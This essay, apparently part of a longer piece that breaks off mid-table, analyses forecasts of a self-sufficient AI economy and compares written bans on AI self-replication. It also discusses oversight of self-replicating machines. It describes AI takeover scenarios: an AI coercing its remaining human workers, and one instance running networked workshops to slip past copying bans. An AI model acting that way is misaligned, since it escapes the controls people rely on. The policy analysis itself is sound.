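Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years of January 2026 and more likely than not will exist within ten. *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* is a debate about this forecast between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes about robots and self-driving cars. Lee gave such a population less than a 10% chance of existing within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, with a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

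Much of their disagreement is about what limits robots. Cotra thinks it is mainly their intelligence, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies, especially their hands, are also far from good enough and break down too often. He also pointed out that the remaining human jobs are widely scattered. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile. He thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants, because so much of the knowledge is in people's heads.

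Cotra replied that companies have good reason to train AI on this knowledge, since a chip shortage is already holding them back, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error. This answer seems stronger for chip plants than for the thousands of less profitable businesses that supply them. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do those jobs, so her ten-year forecast depends heavily on robots that don't exist yet. She also allows that a very intelligent AI could avoid the need for such robots by developing small, partly biological machines that replicate.

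### Why nobody may be able to tell

Cotra expects a period when nobody will know whether a self-sufficient AI population exists. AI systems would be doing most of the research and robots would be common, but people would still be doing odd jobs throughout the supply chain. It would be unclear how many of those people the machines could replace if necessary.

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, she measured this by how much output would fall if all the people left an industry. At present, it would fall by 100% in every major sector. Farm machinery greatly increases the harvest, but it would stand idle with nobody to operate it. She calls the point at which the loss first drops below 100% "adequacy". At "parity", removing the AI would reduce output as much as removing the people, and at "supremacy", removing the people would increase output.

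Adequacy is easy to miss because nobody would hand an industry over to machines that could only just run it. It is also a weaker condition than self-sufficiency. If unattended machines could keep up 5% of normal output, but replacing worn-out equipment took 20% of normal output, the machines would be adequate but their numbers would still shrink.

A partial trial would not settle the matter either. A company could send everyone home from a chip plant for a month, but the plant might keep running on spare parts that people had made earlier. Cotra would like researchers to map the whole supply chain and track how many people it needs. She guesses that it needs tens of millions today. The number matters even before it reaches zero, because an AI that needed only a few hundred people might be able to bribe or coerce them.

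### Davidson and Hadshar's industrial explosion

Cotra's test doesn't say how fast a self-sufficient population would grow. Davidson and Hadshar estimate this for what they call an industrial explosion, which they divide into three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, for example by watching through cameras and giving each person instructions. Better workers (about 2 times), better-run firms (3 times) and more people in manual jobs (2 times) might together raise physical output about tenfold.
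2. Robots and other machines replace the human workers and build more robots and factories.
3. Very small machines build things at close to the limits that physics allows.

The first stage is a one-time gain, because people can only work so efficiently and their numbers don't grow with output. The feedback loop begins in the second stage, when robots build factories that build more robots. A later Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, calls this stage "autonomous replicators".

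Davidson and Hadshar estimate the robots' first doubling time in two ways. One compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note prints billions by mistake). If all of that output were new factories and machines, the stock of capital would double in about two years (5.4/2.6). They think better management by AI could cut this time by a factor of two to four, and settle on a year or less.

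The other method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night (3 times the hours) and matched a very productive person (2 times the output) would do $240,000 of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But a fast-growing robot industry would have to build new factories instead of renting existing ones, and building quickly is expensive, so Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimate to one or two years. They then roughly halve that estimate, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of the robot's price.

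The second method is weaker, as they acknowledge. A robot that earns $100,000 can buy another robot, but the industry that builds it must already have the motors, chips and machine tools. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also estimates less than six months, but it uses much the same reasoning and the same robot price, so its estimate adds little support.

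The note is also inconsistent about its conclusion, giving an initial doubling time on the order of a year in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix. For comparison, the most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

Growth would then accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from cost trends in other industries that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings of the robot population, and the first doublings took a year each, the first three would take 3 years, the next three 1.5 years, the next three 0.75, and so on. The total would never exceed 6 years, however many doublings were added, so something must stop the acceleration. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so Davidson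 and Hadshar suggest that the limit for robots is a doubling time of days or weeks. This comparison is fairly loose, since robots would need chip plants to be built, while flies find their food ready-made.

### Binder's calculation from industry data

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) replaces the average factory with a detailed model of the American economy. The US government publishes input-output tables that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s, and von Neumann worked out how to calculate the maximum growth rate of an economy modeled this way.

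The details are in Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Let x be a list of how much each industry produces in a year. For each dollar of an industry's output, A gives the materials and services it uses up, K the buildings and equipment it needs, and D the part of these that it must replace each year. If every industry grows at the same rate g and nobody consumes anything, then:

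x = Ax + Dx + gKx

The economy's output has to cover the materials used up, replacements for worn-out equipment, and the new equipment needed for growth. The von Neumann growth rate, g, is the highest rate that any mix of industries can sustain, and the doubling time at that rate is ln 2 / g.

Suppose an economy has a single industry. Each dollar of yearly output uses up 40 cents of materials and needs a dollar of equipment, a tenth of which wears out every year. That leaves 50 cents for new equipment, so g is 0.5 and the economy doubles in 1.4 years. If people consume half of the 50 cents, the economy doubles in 2.8 years.

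Real economies grow far more slowly because new factories would have nobody to work in them. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Binder removes this limit by adding an industry that makes robots and another that sells computing power. A $30,000 robot that does $30 of work an hour, day and night, pays for itself in six weeks.

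The technical series gives growth rates, which convert to these doubling times in years. Each row includes the adjustments above it:

| Assumption | Factories run as they do now | Factories run day and night, with maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy need more equipment | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| New equipment takes time to build | 1.5 | 1.2 |
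| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

So "about a year" is a reasonable summary only if people consume very little. Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computers would not significantly affect the growth rate, but in the technical tables it lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 if factories run as they do now, which seems significant.

The American economy could not start growing at this rate immediately, because it produces the wrong mix of goods. Machinery is about 1% of its output now and would be 17% in the fastest-growing mix. In the second part of the series, Binder calculates that energy production would take about four years to double, and about two more to double again. The third part leaves out offices, driver's cabs and other things that industries need only because people work in them. With this and other changes to production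 methods, the doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

Binder's estimate is better than Davidson and Hadshar's because it accounts for which industries supply which. Their agreement on a doubling time of roughly a year is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with helping to suggest their factory method, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments. Both estimates also use dollar values to stand for physical goods, which can cause large errors. By the same method, Ireland's economy could double in about seven months, because multinational companies book profits there that their Irish factories did not produce. Binder excludes Ireland for this reason.

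### Materials, energy and construction

Metals seem unlikely to stop the growth for several doublings. Mining is only about 1% of American output, so it could become much more expensive without taking up much of the economy. Copper is one of the harder cases, because mined ore has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to 0.5% today, but aluminium can replace it in most wiring. According to a reply in the comments on *The Industrial Explosion*, raw materials have never held back growth before. This is weak evidence about an economy that doubles every year, since no economy has grown that fast.

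Energy is more of a problem. Binder finds that building four times as much industry would largely exhaust the world's oil, and burning coal instead would be catastrophic for the climate. If factories run day and night, switching to nuclear power or to solar panels with batteries would lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 years to about 1.4 or 1.5. The solar figure assumes four hours of battery storage, which Binder agreed in the comments was not enough.

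Construction delays matter more as growth gets faster. If new equipment becomes usable only after a delay of L years, and r is the growth rate without any delay, the actual rate g satisfies g = r × e^(−gL). With r at 0.8 and a delay of one year, g is about 0.49. Doubling r to 1.6 raises g only to about 0.75. Improving factories therefore adds less and less to growth unless they can also be built sooner. Binder thinks robot crews could build a factory in three to six months, and notes that Tesla's Shanghai plant took 168 days.

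Several commenters on the series expected advanced chips to be the bottleneck. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, but conceded that the tables might obscure the problem by grouping chips with a larger industry. The concession seems important because a small share by cost can be misleading, as a small share by weight can.

Lee's worry about repairs is easier to quantify. At Binder's rates, a robot does about $5,000 of work a week. If repairs took one day and $1,000 each week, the robot would pay for itself in about nine weeks instead of six. Frequent breakdowns would slow the growth without stopping it, as long as other robots could do the repairs. But this assumes that robots can do a person's job, which Lee doubts.

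As at the Liuzhou plant, the tasks left to people could limit production across the whole economy. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti call such tasks "weak links". Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, everyone could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it ran short of workers. Binder expects that AI would probably have learned the last tasks by then. The arithmetic is right if people can do the remaining jobs and are willing to move to them, which could mean relocating to a mine in Chile.

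The same case shows that an economy can grow a great deal without being self-sufficient. An economy that needed people for one task in 20 could grow 20-fold, but it would stop if the people died.

All of these calculations assume AI that can do any job a person can. According to a note accompanying Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but is very little help in judging how likely it is. That seems fair, since the analysis counters the view that machines could not physically multiply so fast but doesn't predict when the AI that would run them will exist.

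### Whether any economy replicates itself

The conceptual objection is that human economies already do all this. Steelworks supply toolmakers, toolmakers supply steelworks, and people raise and train the next generation of workers for both. *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* explains that Von Neumann's growth model describes any closed economy that provides all its own goods. The model applies whether the workers are people or robots, and *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) extends it to biology. If this kind of growth counts as self-replication, then the United States replicates itself too, and calling an AI economy self-replicating doesn't distinguish it from a human one.

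Binder's own results support this objection. In the third part of the series, Binder finds that the rate at which American industry could grow if labour were free has more than halved since 1947, because modern factories use more machinery for each unit of output. But nobody would say that American industry was closer to replicating itself in 1947, when it needed far more workers.

The growth model also has nothing like the tape in von Neumann's other machine. It tracks quantities of steel and electricity and assumes that somebody knows how to use them. In a human economy, much of the description φ is in people's heads, as Lee argues about chip plants. Binder assumes that AGI could do whatever the workers did, and so would have that knowledge.

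One reply is to accept the conclusion, as Freitas and Merkle do. An AI economy would be unusual in that it could do without people. Cotra's test checks for this, and no human economy can pass it because its workers are human. In the reverse test, people would have to do without modern machinery. Cotra estimates that this would cut farm yields by well over 90%, but people would still grow some food.

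This reply works, but it changes the subject from replication to independence. A group of machines that ran and repaired itself for centuries without adding a robot would be independent but would not be replicating. Cotra avoids this by requiring the AI systems to keep making more copies, so her definition covers both. Binder's calculation covers growth and, by assuming full automation, also assumes independence.

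Even then, by the NASA team's definitions, an economy that adds robots, mines and power plants is growing rather than replicating. It would replicate if it sent out enough machines to start a separate economy elsewhere, as an ant colony sends out ants to start a new colony. The economy's members, including models, robots and chip plants, do multiply, but each needs the others to do so. It seems most accurate to say that a self-sufficient AI population replicates its members and grows as a whole.

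### The four questions for a whole population

Treating the population as the "self" changes most of the answers, even if no individual machine changes at all:

| Question | One robot or one model | The whole population |
|---|---|---|
| What does the process copy? | One body design, or one set of files | Every kind of machine and model that the population needs |
| Can the product make more? | Only with a great deal of help | Yes, as part of the population |
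| What comes from outside? | Nearly everything | Ore, sunlight and other natural resources |
| Who decides to make another? | Usually a person | People or AI systems; the definition allows either |

The third answer changes the most. The AI-run workshop imports its chips because another company makes them. If that company's plant were also part of a self-sufficient population, the workshop would still buy the same chips from the same plant, but they would no longer be imports. Anyone can raise a closure figure by drawing the boundary more widely. Cotra's version avoids being trivial because she first draws the boundary to exclude every human being, then asks whether what remains can continue.

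Her test leaves the fourth question open because it removes people only hypothetically. A self-sufficient population could still obey its owners completely for as long as they lived, and the owners could have it build houses instead of factories, or build nothing. A commenter on Binder's series objected that if humans stay in control, the economy can grow only as fast as their demand for goods, and asked who would buy a car every other day. Others replied that governments might want unlimited quantities of weapons. Binder similarly argues that, because countries compete, some government would always allow the growth even if most did not.

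Cotra thinks AI systems might take control of the world without being self-sufficient, while people still did essential physical work for them. She considers self-sufficiency most important for the risk that AI kills everyone, because systems that killed everyone before they could maintain their own power plants would destroy themselves too.

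## How written bans on self-replication are worded

Most written rules about self-replicating AI are single sentences in longer lists of dangers. Six texts published between 2017 and 2026 contain such a sentence, four from scientists and campaigners and two from the European Union. None fully defines self-replication. They also differ in whether the trigger is how people design a system, what it can do, or what it actually does. An AI that runs a workshop could meet these conditions years apart.

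### Statements by scientists and campaigners

The oldest of the six texts is Principle 22 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles that AI researchers drew up around a conference at Asilomar, California. It calls for "strict safety and control measures" on AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" if this could lead to "rapidly increasing quality or quantity", but it doesn't prohibit such systems. Pan and colleagues, who ran the Fudan experiments, cite the principles as a warning that the ability to replicate and improve itself would be enough for AI to outsmart humans one day, which is a stronger claim than Principle 22 makes. Principle 22 is also the only one of the six texts with a condition about speed. A workshop that doubled every 26 weeks would presumably meet that condition, and one that built a single copy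 of itself in a decade probably would not.

Twenty-four experts agreed on a much stricter sentence in March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing. According to *AI Safety in China #13*, the experts included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and a former Chinese vice foreign minister, Fu Ying. The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is that an AI system should not be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers exact copies and also "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", so the rule would still apply to a workshop that trained a newer model for every new rack instead of copying the old one.

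Because the sentence is about ability, a system can cross the line without copying anything. Researchers told the Fudan agents to copy themselves, which is a sort of approval, but the copying process did not require it. On this reading, the 11 systems that succeeded in the follow-up study were already over the line, and anyone can download the models they ran on. Under the nonbinding Beijing statement, developers should show, by tests or even mathematical proof, that their systems will not cross it. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, also nonbinding, calls for developers to show this to the authorities in their own countries.

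The "and" in "approval and assistance" may matter too. Taken literally, the phrase requires both, so a system that has permission to copy itself still violates the ban if it can do so without help. A fully automatic workshop that built a second one and started its own model there would violate the ban even with permission. The signatories may have meant only that people should stay involved.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. The call does not mention self-replication, but the questions and answers below its French version on the campaign's website, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, include an example of a ban on developing and deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The campaign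 attributes this example to a consensus of Chinese and American scientists, but leaves out the requirement for human assistance and the part about new systems of similar ability. If a person authorised a fully automatic workshop to copy itself, the ban in the example would not forbid this, but the Beijing sentence, taken literally, would.

The campaign does not endorse any particular red line, and its priorities seem to have changed. In September 2026, the two organisations that manage it and a third published AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). The statement asks governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, but does not mention self-replication.

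The World Economic Forum (2025) gives an example of a red line that bans an act, "engaging in unauthorized self-replication". Such a rule is easier to apply, since an inspector only needs evidence of what has happened. But it applies much later, because the workshop could finish all 104 of its racks without breaking the rule, as long as no copying had started.

The latest of the six texts is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which 908 people and 313 organisations have signed, including Bengio and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Under the heading "No Reckless Architectures", it states that AI systems "must not be designed so that they can self-replicate". The same sentence covers systems that improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. It has no exception for human approval, and "autonomously" applies only to self-improvement,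 so read literally it bans even a system that copies itself only when its owner asks. That reading is probably too strict, because in the Future of Life Institute's PDF version the signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles.

The phrase "designed so that they can" is harder to interpret. As far as anyone knows, Alibaba did not intend Qwen2.5 72B to copy itself, and the model could do so because it was good at using computers in general. The clause therefore misses every model in the Fudan experiments if it refers to the designer's purpose. If it refers to the result of the design, it covers almost any model that is good at running commands and can reach its own weights, which would ban many of the agents people use now.

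### The European Union's texts

The two European texts are the only ones of the six with a connection to binding law, and neither prohibits self-replication. One is the European Commission's *Recital 110*, an introductory paragraph of the EU's AI Act that helps people interpret the law but creates no duties. It lists risks that international discussions have identified, including models "making copies of themselves or ‘self-replicating’ or training other models" and the capacity to control physical systems. A self-copying factory would combine these two capabilities, but the recital lists them one item apart and doesn't connect them.

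The other is a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign it can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Other companies must show compliance another way. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and Alibaba, whose models the Fudan group used in its first study, are not listed as signatories.

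The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to the most advanced models, and its drafters expected it to cover 5 to 15 companies. It lists fourteen capabilities that can create serious risk. The tenth is the ability to "self-replicate, self-improve, or modify its own implementation environment", and the fourteenth is the ability to control physical systems. The chapter also requires companies to assess the risk of losing control of a model, and it lists self-replication and the autonomous creation of AI systems as possible causes.

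A company that finds a risk unacceptable must add safeguards and reassess the model, and may have to restrict it or withdraw it from the market. If the company finds the risk acceptable, it can go ahead. So a company may sell a model that can copy itself, as long as it can justify the decision to the EU's AI Office. The chapter's glossary defines "self-exfiltration", in which a model takes its own weights out of secure storage, but not self-replication.

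This code comes closer to covering hardware than the other five texts. A model's "implementation environment" could include the computers it runs on. Companies must also update their reports to the AI Office if a model's circumstances change materially, for example through an increase in inference compute, the computing power available to the model when it runs. The drafters were probably thinking of a model that gets more computing power for each task, but it would be hard to argue that adding 104 racks isn't a material change.

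These duties fall on the company that provides the model. If the workshop's owner licensed the model from another company, the provider would have to reassess it but might not know that the workshop existed.

### The six wordings compared

| Text | What triggers it | Does human approval lift it? | Do new systems of similar ability count? | Does it mention hardware? | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
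| Asilomar principle 22 | Design, if growth could be rapid | Not a ban; asks for strict control | Not mentioned | No | No |
| Beijing statement | Ability | Yes, together with human assistance | Yes | No | No |
| Global Call's example | Ability | Yes | Not mentioned | No | No |
| EU recital 110 | Risk that models copy themselves | Not a ban | Lists training other models as well | Physical systems, as a separate item | No, but it helps to interpret a binding law |
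| EU code of practice | Ability, as a source of risk | Not a ban; the company must find the risk acceptable | Lists creating AI systems as well | Physical systems and computing power, as separate items | Companies that sign it |
| Pro-Human Declaration | Design | No | Not mentioned | No | No |

The next table shows how these texts differ when applied to the AI-run workshop's four products, from the pump to the second workshop with its own copy of the AI. For each product, it assumes that nobody approved making it, that the developers meant the AI to be able to make it, and that the model is advanced enough for the EU code to apply. For the texts about design or ability, "yes" means that making the product would show that the text covers the system.

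| Text | (a) Pump | (b) Server | (c) Server running the model | (d) Second workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principle 22 | No | Only on a broad reading | Yes, if copies could multiply rapidly | Yes, if copies could multiply rapidly |
| Beijing statement | No | Only on a broad reading | Yes | Yes |
| Global Call's example | No | Only on a broad reading | Yes | Yes |
| EU recital 110 | No | No | Yes, as a risk | Yes, as a risk |
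| EU code of practice | No | Perhaps, as a change in computing power | Yes, as a risk to assess | Yes, as a risk to assess |
| Pro-Human Declaration | No | Only on a broad reading | Yes | Yes |

The broad reading of (b) relies on the word "improve", which appears alongside "copy" or "replicate" in all four statements by scientists and campaigners. If the AI system includes its hardware, an AI that builds itself a server has improved itself, at least slightly. The improvement would have to be significant under the Global Call's example, and adding one server to a large data centre would not be a significant improvement.

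All six texts treat (c) and (d) alike because in both cases they apply to the running copy of the model. The machine tools, robot arms and drawings do not affect the result, although they allow the second workshop to build a third.

### Ordinary automation under a broad reading

If "self-replicate" means helping to make more machines of one's own kind, the Cruzr robots in UBTECH's Liuzhou plant already do it. The Beijing statement would still allow this, because managers approve the robots and people help to build them. The Declaration has no such exception, so it permits what the plant does only if "self-replicate" has a narrower meaning. The same applies to OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, which AI helped to design, if designing a chip counts as part of making it.

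Cloud computing is a more awkward case, because the software that starts extra instances when demand rises makes real copies. If that software counts as part of the AI system, the system can copy itself by design. A literal reading of the Declaration would then prohibit the system, though hardly any of the signatories can have wanted that.

Under the Beijing wording, the answer depends on whether an operator who writes a rule for starting new instances has explicitly approved every instance started under it. It seems reasonable to think so, since otherwise someone would have to approve thousands of instances a day. But then the workshop's owner could also approve, once, a rule that the workshop and each new one build another every 26 weeks. After four years there would be 256 workshops, all covered by that one approval. The Beijing wording also requires assistance, so it might still prohibit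 this, but the Global Call's example would not.

An approval exception is probably still necessary. Without one, a rule has to distinguish the Liuzhou plant from a dangerous factory by its definition of self-replication alone, and the definitions in use don't do that well. A better exception might limit how many copies one approval can cover or how long the approval lasts, but none of the six texts sets either limit.

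### Self-copying factories under a narrow reading

Pan and colleagues count only running copies of the AI itself as self-replication. If a regulator adopted that definition, a small change to (d) would exempt the second workshop from the rule. Suppose the second workshop has no copy of the AI, and the original instance controls its machines over a network. No weights have moved and no new instance has started, so by this definition nothing has replicated. The original instance could then build more workshops. If their number doubled every 26 weeks, that one instance would be running sixteen after two years.

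To run sixteen workshops, the AI could add the new servers to the pool of computers that runs the original, which Pan and colleagues would not count as a copy either. A single instance of today's models may be unable to run that many workshops, in which case the AI would soon have to copy itself and the rule would apply.

The second red line in the Beijing statement might cover the remote workshops. It says AI systems should not take actions that "unduly increase" their power and influence, and building sixteen unapproved workshops would be a good candidate. The EU code might cover them too, because its list of risky capabilities is open-ended and companies have to interpret it according to its purpose. Under either document, somebody would have to judge power or risk, and a red line on copying was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

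A factory could also copy itself without any AI, as Freitas and Merkle expected early replicators to do. If ordinary industrial software controlled the factory, none of the six texts would cover it, since they all concern AI systems or models. That limit is reasonable for rules about AI, but it means a company could remove the AI from its factory and let the factory keep doubling without crossing any of the red lines.

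### The poll behind the Declaration

According to the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 76% of likely American voters agreed with the Declaration's clause on reckless architectures. The institute surveyed 1,004 people online on February 19 and 20, 2026. It weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age, vote in the 2024 election and performance on attention checks, which included questions about politicians who don't exist. The institute reports a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points, about the same as for a simple random sample of 435 people.

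The question asked about four things at once, which is a bigger problem here than sampling error. A respondent alarmed by the thought of AI controlling nuclear weapons could easily agree that AI must not be designed to do any of the four without considering self-replication at all. So 76% may not be the minimum for self-replication alone. Logically it should be, since agreeing about all four means agreeing about each, but people don't usually answer polls that way.

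In the same poll, 83% of respondents agreed that powerful AI systems must have a mechanism that lets people shut them down promptly. At least 7% of the sample therefore wanted an off-switch but did not agree with a clause that includes a ban on resisting shutdown, which suggests that the bundle did affect the answers. They may have objected to something else in the clause or to its wording, but the poll doesn't show which.

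The published results don't define self-replication either. Respondents may have pictured a computer virus, a model copying its weights, a robot factory or nothing in particular. The poll is fairly good evidence that most American voters dislike the idea of AI that people cannot contain, though the institute was testing its own text. It provides hardly any evidence about whether they would object to an AI that builds servers with its owner's permission. A pollster would have to describe that case and ask about it separately.

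### Bills in the US Congress

The two best-known American proposals of September 2026 have triggers other than self-replication. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a proposed ban on superintelligence on September 3 (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*), but had not yet released the full text (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It does not mention replication or manufacture. An AI that could run a whole industrial economy would probably meet the first definition even if it never built anything.

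Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively improve themselves or change their own objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026). That account, which draws on a summary Khanna gave to CNBC, does not mention self-replication or AI systems that make hardware. But the bill would add controls to stop models from escaping laboratories and spreading over the internet, which would cover much of what evaluators mean by replication. It would also regulate the advanced chips that AI laboratories use, and chips are the part that would be hardest for a workshop to make for itself.

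A proposal from June does name self-replication. Sherman (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, asked Congress to declare that the government should work with AI companies on research into controlling AI systems' ability to develop "self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication" or goals of their own. The amendment was a "sense of Congress", which expresses an opinion and is not binding.

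The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026), a bill from July, comes closer to covering the workshop, though it does not use the word "self-replication". It would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their most expensive systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days. Its definition of an AI system includes hardware that operates autonomously by using AI, so the whole workshop might count as one, whereas this is unclear under all six of the other texts. The bill would not prohibit the workshop from building another. But it counts as an incident any case, outside testing, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, such as gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. If the AI built a second workshop that nobody wanted and ran it over a network, the company would have to report it, even though no model had copied itself.

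## Oversight proposed for systems that make their own equipment

Most written bans cover an AI that copies itself or could do so, and an AI-run workshop could build a lot of equipment before anyone thought to apply them. Before modern AI, engineers who planned self-replicating machines paid more attention to the equipment. Several wanted machines that could build nothing unless people supplied something from outside, such as a radio signal or an artificial fuel. Current proposals mostly regulate who may create an AI agent, start a project or buy chips, rather than the machines themselves.

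### Remote control of the lunar factory

The lunar factory NASA designed in 1980 would have run largely by itself, but *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), NASA's summary of the design, describes it as "remotely controlled" and "reprogrammable". A radio signal takes little more than a second to reach the Moon, so people on Earth could have told the factory to make goods instead of a second factory. The team also wanted the first demonstration systems to start under remote control and become fully automatic in stages. People would then have had less practice controlling the machines as the machines became more capable.

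This kind of control could still work at greater distances. A signal to Mars takes about 3 to 22 minutes each way. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a book from Shanghai AI Laboratory, therefore leave urgent actions to the machines on site, while people on Earth generally review changes to a mission's objectives. Building another factory is not very urgent, so the request could wait up to 44 minutes for the signal to reach Earth and the answer to return.

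### Machines that need outside instructions or parts

The most detailed early rules were for molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building things with molecular precision. Some designs involved microscopic machines that copied themselves, and people feared that escaped machines would turn plants and animals into more machines ("grey goo"). The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes the technology, held a workshop on the problem in California in February 1999. The version of Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines* from June 2000 rules out replicators that could copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. It suggests several precautions:

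- Artificial fuel or "vitamins": the machine depends on a substance that doesn't exist in nature, so it stops when people stop supplying it.
- Broadcast instructions: the machine can replicate only while it receives a transmission.
- Shared control signals: the signals pass through the whole device, so a piece that breaks off can't work alone.
- Termination dates: the device stops working after a set time.
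- Encrypted plans: if a machine carries its own plans, any copying error scrambles them, so a mutant can't build anything.
- Audit trails: replicating systems keep records that let people trace each machine.

In von Neumann's terms, a broadcast machine that stores no plans is a constructor without a tape. It can build a second constructor while the signal lasts, but neither has the description φ(M), so both stop building when the signal stops. Freitas and Merkle think this design would virtually eliminate the chance of replication outside a highly artificial setting. The vitamin design instead makes the machine depend on imported parts or materials, as a factory does when it can't make its own chips.

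A later version of the guidelines, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006), defines an autonomous replicator as a device that contains all the machinery needed to build devices like itself, along with the instructions and the means to interpret them. A broadcast machine doesn't meet this definition because it doesn't contain its own instructions. The definition doesn't mention fuel, so a machine that depends on an artificial fuel might count as autonomous even though people could stop it by withholding the fuel.

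Eric Drexler, who had warned about runaway replicators in 1986, and Chris Phoenix argued in 2004 that manufacturers didn't need self-replicating machines. A factory could use many tiny, specialised tools fixed in place, as on a production line. Jacobstein compares one of these tools, removed from the factory, to a light bulb pulled from its socket. Freitas and Merkle reach a similar conclusion by listing what a dangerous replicator would need. Following the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, they give five abilities: moving around, protecting itself with a shell, controlling its own construction, turning whatever it finds into raw material, and building. The AI-run workshop controls its own construction and can do some building, but it stays where it is and buys its metal.

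### The case against a total ban

In 2000, Freitas proposed an international moratorium only on hardware replicators that forage for themselves, which would allow software simulations to continue. Freitas and Merkle also favored banning the most dangerous kinds of replicators and regulating the rest according to risk, much as governments let anyone buy a highway flare but restrict plastic explosives. They expected governments to adopt such rules without much campaigning. For example, they doubted that the US Food and Drug Administration would ever approve for general use a non-biological medical device that could replicate inside a patient.

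The Foresight Institute argues against a complete ban because even one that was 99.99% effective would leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it. But this argument would count against most prohibitions, and a ban that few people break still leaves fewer dangerous machines to deal with. Freitas and Merkle add that a ban would stop responsible groups from developing defences. They also quote Glenn Reynolds, who blames an 1875 British law against private experiments with explosives and rockets for German missiles later hitting London "rather than the other way around". This is weak evidence, because many other things happened in the seventy years between. The point about defences is better, although the computer scientist Bill Joy objected that the proposed defences looked too dangerous to use.

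The Foresight guidelines were voluntary. Their drafters hoped to repeat the success of the US rules on recombinant DNA, which privately funded biologists followed although they didn't have to. Later versions added scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments could rate their own compliance from 0 to 5. The drafters also suggested cheaper insurance for companies that complied and, eventually, unannounced inspections. The DNA precedent is encouraging but indirect, because biologists already had that technology in their laboratories, while the guidelines mainly concerned machines that nobody had built. Following them didn't require anyone to give up a working product or a profitable factory.

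### When an AI supplies the instructions

Broadcast designs assume that people control the transmitter. In the workshop, the AI writes the instructions, so the safeguard may protect very little.

A ban on copying the AI might not cover sixteen workshops that one instance runs over a network. Yet that arrangement is close to a broadcast architecture, which Freitas and Merkle consider one of the main ways to make replicators safe. Its safety depends partly on who controls the connection. If people control it, they can stop all sixteen workshops at once, which is easier than finding sixteen independent copies of the AI. If the AI controls it, the workshops still depend on something outside themselves, but not on people.

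Encrypted plans are similarly limited because they protect against random copying errors, whereas an AI that redesigns its machines changes the plans deliberately. Imported parts are a better safeguard because having the design for a processor doesn't give an AI the processor itself.

### Four current proposals

The table shows how four current proposals apply to the workshop's products: (a) a replacement pump, (b) an extra server, (c) an extra server running the workshop's own model, and (d) a second workshop with its own copy of the AI.

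| Proposal | What triggers it | Who acts | Products it would reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | A new unit or plant | The owner or a public official | (d), and also (b) and (c) if each server needs approval |
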